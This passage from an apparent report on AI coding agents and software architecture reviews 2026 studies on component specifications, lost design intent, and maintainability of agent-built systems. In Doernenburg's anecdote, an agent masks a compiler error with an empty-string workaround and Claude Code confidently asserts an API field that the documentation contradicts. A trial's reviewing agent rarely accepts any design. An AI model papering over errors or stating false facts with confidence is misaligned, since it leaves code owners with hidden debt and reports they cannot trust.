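Where the constraints come from also matters. *Assistants, Not Architects* (2026) describes four ways to involve a model in designing networked systems: asking for a complete design at once, letting it reason in several steps, having it extract specifications from documents, and having experts drive the specification. The choice significantly affected the results. The paper distinguishes an architect, who knows how the parts interact, from a specialist, who knows one part's hidden limits, and argues that good design needs both. For the shop, the specialist may be whoever pays the hosting bill. The owner would benefit from collecting such limits first, then asking the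 agent for at least two designs and what each would cost under them.

### Concurrency and concerns that cross modules

Suppose two copies of the shop's notifications program take messages from the same queue, and a fault delivers one refund message to both. Each copy checks whether the email has gone out, finds that it hasn't, and sends it, so the customer gets two emails. A test that handles one refund at a time would pass, and a reviewer reading either module's code would see nothing wrong.

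Recording the refund before sending the email prevents the duplicate, but if the program crashes between the two steps, the customer gets no email. An agent can write either version but can't know which failure the owner would rather accept, which is why the earlier list of questions includes whether a customer may ever get the same email twice.

*Component-based Development for the Era of AI Coding Agents* (Bureš, Plášil and colleagues, 2026), a Charles University technical report on programs for small devices, argues that a component's correctness depends on facts that an agent is likely to infer wrongly from the code and the framework's interfaces. One is which part of the system runs a callback, a function that the framework calls when something happens. If it runs in the loop that delivers all events, a slow callback delays every other event. Another such fact is whether a component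 that receives data copies it or keeps using the original, which may later change or disappear.

Their method, COMPAID, records these facts in a specification for each component before any code exists. In one example, a component displays a status page and counts the signals it receives from another component. Its specification states that the callback blocks the event loop while it runs, that the other component must start first, and that the web server keeps using the settings object it was given. The agents may not add communication between components that the specification doesn't declare, including through shared data.

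Bureš and colleagues make a convincing case that the information is missing, but they have not measured whether supplying it prevents errors. Their position paper describes a trial of one application with four components on one kind of chip. They report a clearer structure than in code generated directly from requests, but they give no error counts. The trial also offers no evidence about data that several servers share, as the shop's servers do. A direct test would have agents build the same components with and without these facts, then run each version many times with different timings.

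In the trial, the agent that reviewed the designs kept finding minor technical problems and rarely concluded that a design was good enough. A concurrency review therefore needs a fixed checklist and a stopping point too.

Other concerns, such as login, logging and error handling, cross modules because every module must treat them in the same way. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives an example from CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. It already supported GitHub, and Doernenburg asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to add support for GitLab, a similar service. Some requests to these services include a login token and others don't, so the GitHub code marked the token as optional. The agent wrote GitLab functions that always required one.

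When this caused a compiler error, the agent fixed it by passing an empty string whenever there was no token. The program then worked, but half of the application now used an empty string to mean "not logged in", while the other half used the language's own marker for a missing value. The agent should have added a question mark to the token's type in the function declaration. If it had copied the other half's convention, the compiler could have enforced it everywhere. This was therefore a failure of ability, and it is not obvious that a longer instruction file or a behavioural test would have prevented it.

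### Systems whose reasons nobody wrote down

Suppose the shop's orders table stores two email addresses for each order, the customer's current one and the one given at purchase. An agent that moves contact details to the customers module may mistake the purchase address for a leftover copy and delete it. The accounts department needs that address when a customer disputes a payment, but no comment or test records this.

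Bureš and colleagues argue that agents working on existing systems have to reconstruct the design intent from code that wasn't written to document it. They say this leads to hidden dependencies, architectural drift and repeated rediscovery of the same decisions. The argument is plausible, but the report does not test it, since its trial involved building a new application.

Ghimire and Damian cite the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that much of the knowledge about a program is in its developers' heads. Human newcomers acquire it over weeks by reading code and talking to colleagues. Instruction files are of limited help to agents because they seldom give reasons for their rules. Ghimire and Damian also cite a census of popular GitHub projects, which found that 74% of the directives written for agents give no reason. An agent that knows a rule but not its purpose can't tell when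 a change makes the rule obsolete.

Doernenburg's other examples complicate this account. The agent repeated the code for building web addresses in several places, although the application already had functions for it. Some of the copies lacked an option for overriding the base address during tests, a feature whose purpose is easy to miss. But the agent also proposed a cache that nothing required, and wrote complicated logic for a quirk that GitHub has and GitLab doesn't. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.5, insisted that GitLab's reply contained a link to the user's picture, although the documentation said otherwise. In these cases better records would not have been enough, because the agent misread or ignored facts that were already in the code or the documentation.

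Doernenburg calls the exercise an anecdote, and the models are from 2024 and 2025. He found Sonnet 4.5 clearly better than Sonnet 3.5 and now uses Claude Code regularly, but he still thinks agents without careful oversight tend to add technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder).

An agent could try to recover the lost reasons from a project's history. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan et al. (2026) gave four models commits from three open-source data systems, Cassandra, Hadoop and Tajo, and asked them to write down the design decision behind each change. They compared the answers with the decisions the projects had documented. They also inspected answers by hand, because they warn that automatic similarity scores can't distinguish architectural reasoning from a rewording of the code change.

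The same problem is worse in a system with no records, because nobody can check the agent's answer against them. An agent might say the shop's second email address is a backup, which is plausible but wrong. A team should label recovered reasons as guesses until somebody who knows the system confirms them, and have the agent ask before it deletes anything whose purpose it had to guess. If everyone who knew has left, the safest course is to test with the people who use the system.

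### Three systems built with AI

The Software Improvement Group's *Agentic AI in software engineering works best with a human* (2026) compares three whole systems. The company rates software from 1 to 5 stars against a benchmark of more than 30,000 systems. It considers 4 stars a good start for a new system and likens anything below 2 stars to legacy software that is slow and risky to change.

| System | How people and agents built it | Maintainability | Architecture |
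|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender, a browser engine from the company Cursor | Hundreds of agents worked for a week, largely without people | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude's C Compiler, from Anthropic | Sixteen agents worked for about two weeks in a test environment that a researcher had set up | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenClaw, a personal assistant | People designed the structure and reviewed changes, with AI writing much of the code | 3.1 | 4.4 |

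The Software Improvement Group attributes the difference to the people behind OpenClaw, who defined the module boundaries before and during the work, used tests to anchor the design and removed duplicates. This explanation fits the evidence that agents follow a written architecture better than they invent one. But the company sells Sigrid, the tool that produced the ratings, and recommends it in the same article.

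Comparing three systems also can't isolate the effect of human involvement. A browser engine and a compiler are much harder to structure than an assistant that connects existing services, and the three projects differed in purpose, length and number of contributors. The two weak systems are both written in Rust, and FastRender's ratings shifted by 0.1 to 0.2 stars after the company improved its analysis of large Rust codebases. That shift is far too small to explain the gap, but it shows that the ratings depend on the tool. The company describes the results as early signals. A fair test would have agents build the same program twice, once with a person setting the module boundaries and once without.

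### Java projects that adopted agents

Evidence from established projects suggests the opposite. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) followed 74 open-source Java projects for six months before and after they began using coding agents, and compared them with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agent use. Each month, a program counted four architectural smells in the dependencies between parts of the code. The most common by far was the cyclic dependency, in which parts depend on each other in a circle. The others were parts that depend on less stable parts, parts with too many connections in both directions, and parts that have grown too large.

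Relative to the comparison group, the number of smells rose by 1.1%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, since the drop came from the growth in code. They suggest that agents may write complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them. That would reconcile their result with the rise in complexity that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found, but nobody has tested the idea.

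The finding is reassuring for projects that already have a structure and maintainers who look after it, but it is less precise than "no change" suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. The analysis tool also failed most often on the largest projects, which therefore dropped out of the analysis.

Larsen and Moghaddam measured the shape of the dependencies without a record of the architecture each team intended, so their count would miss a violation like the shop's shortcut. They note that the results may differ for new projects, where agents shape the structure from the start. The effect on smell density was still growing at the end of the six months, so they advise checking again after a year or more.
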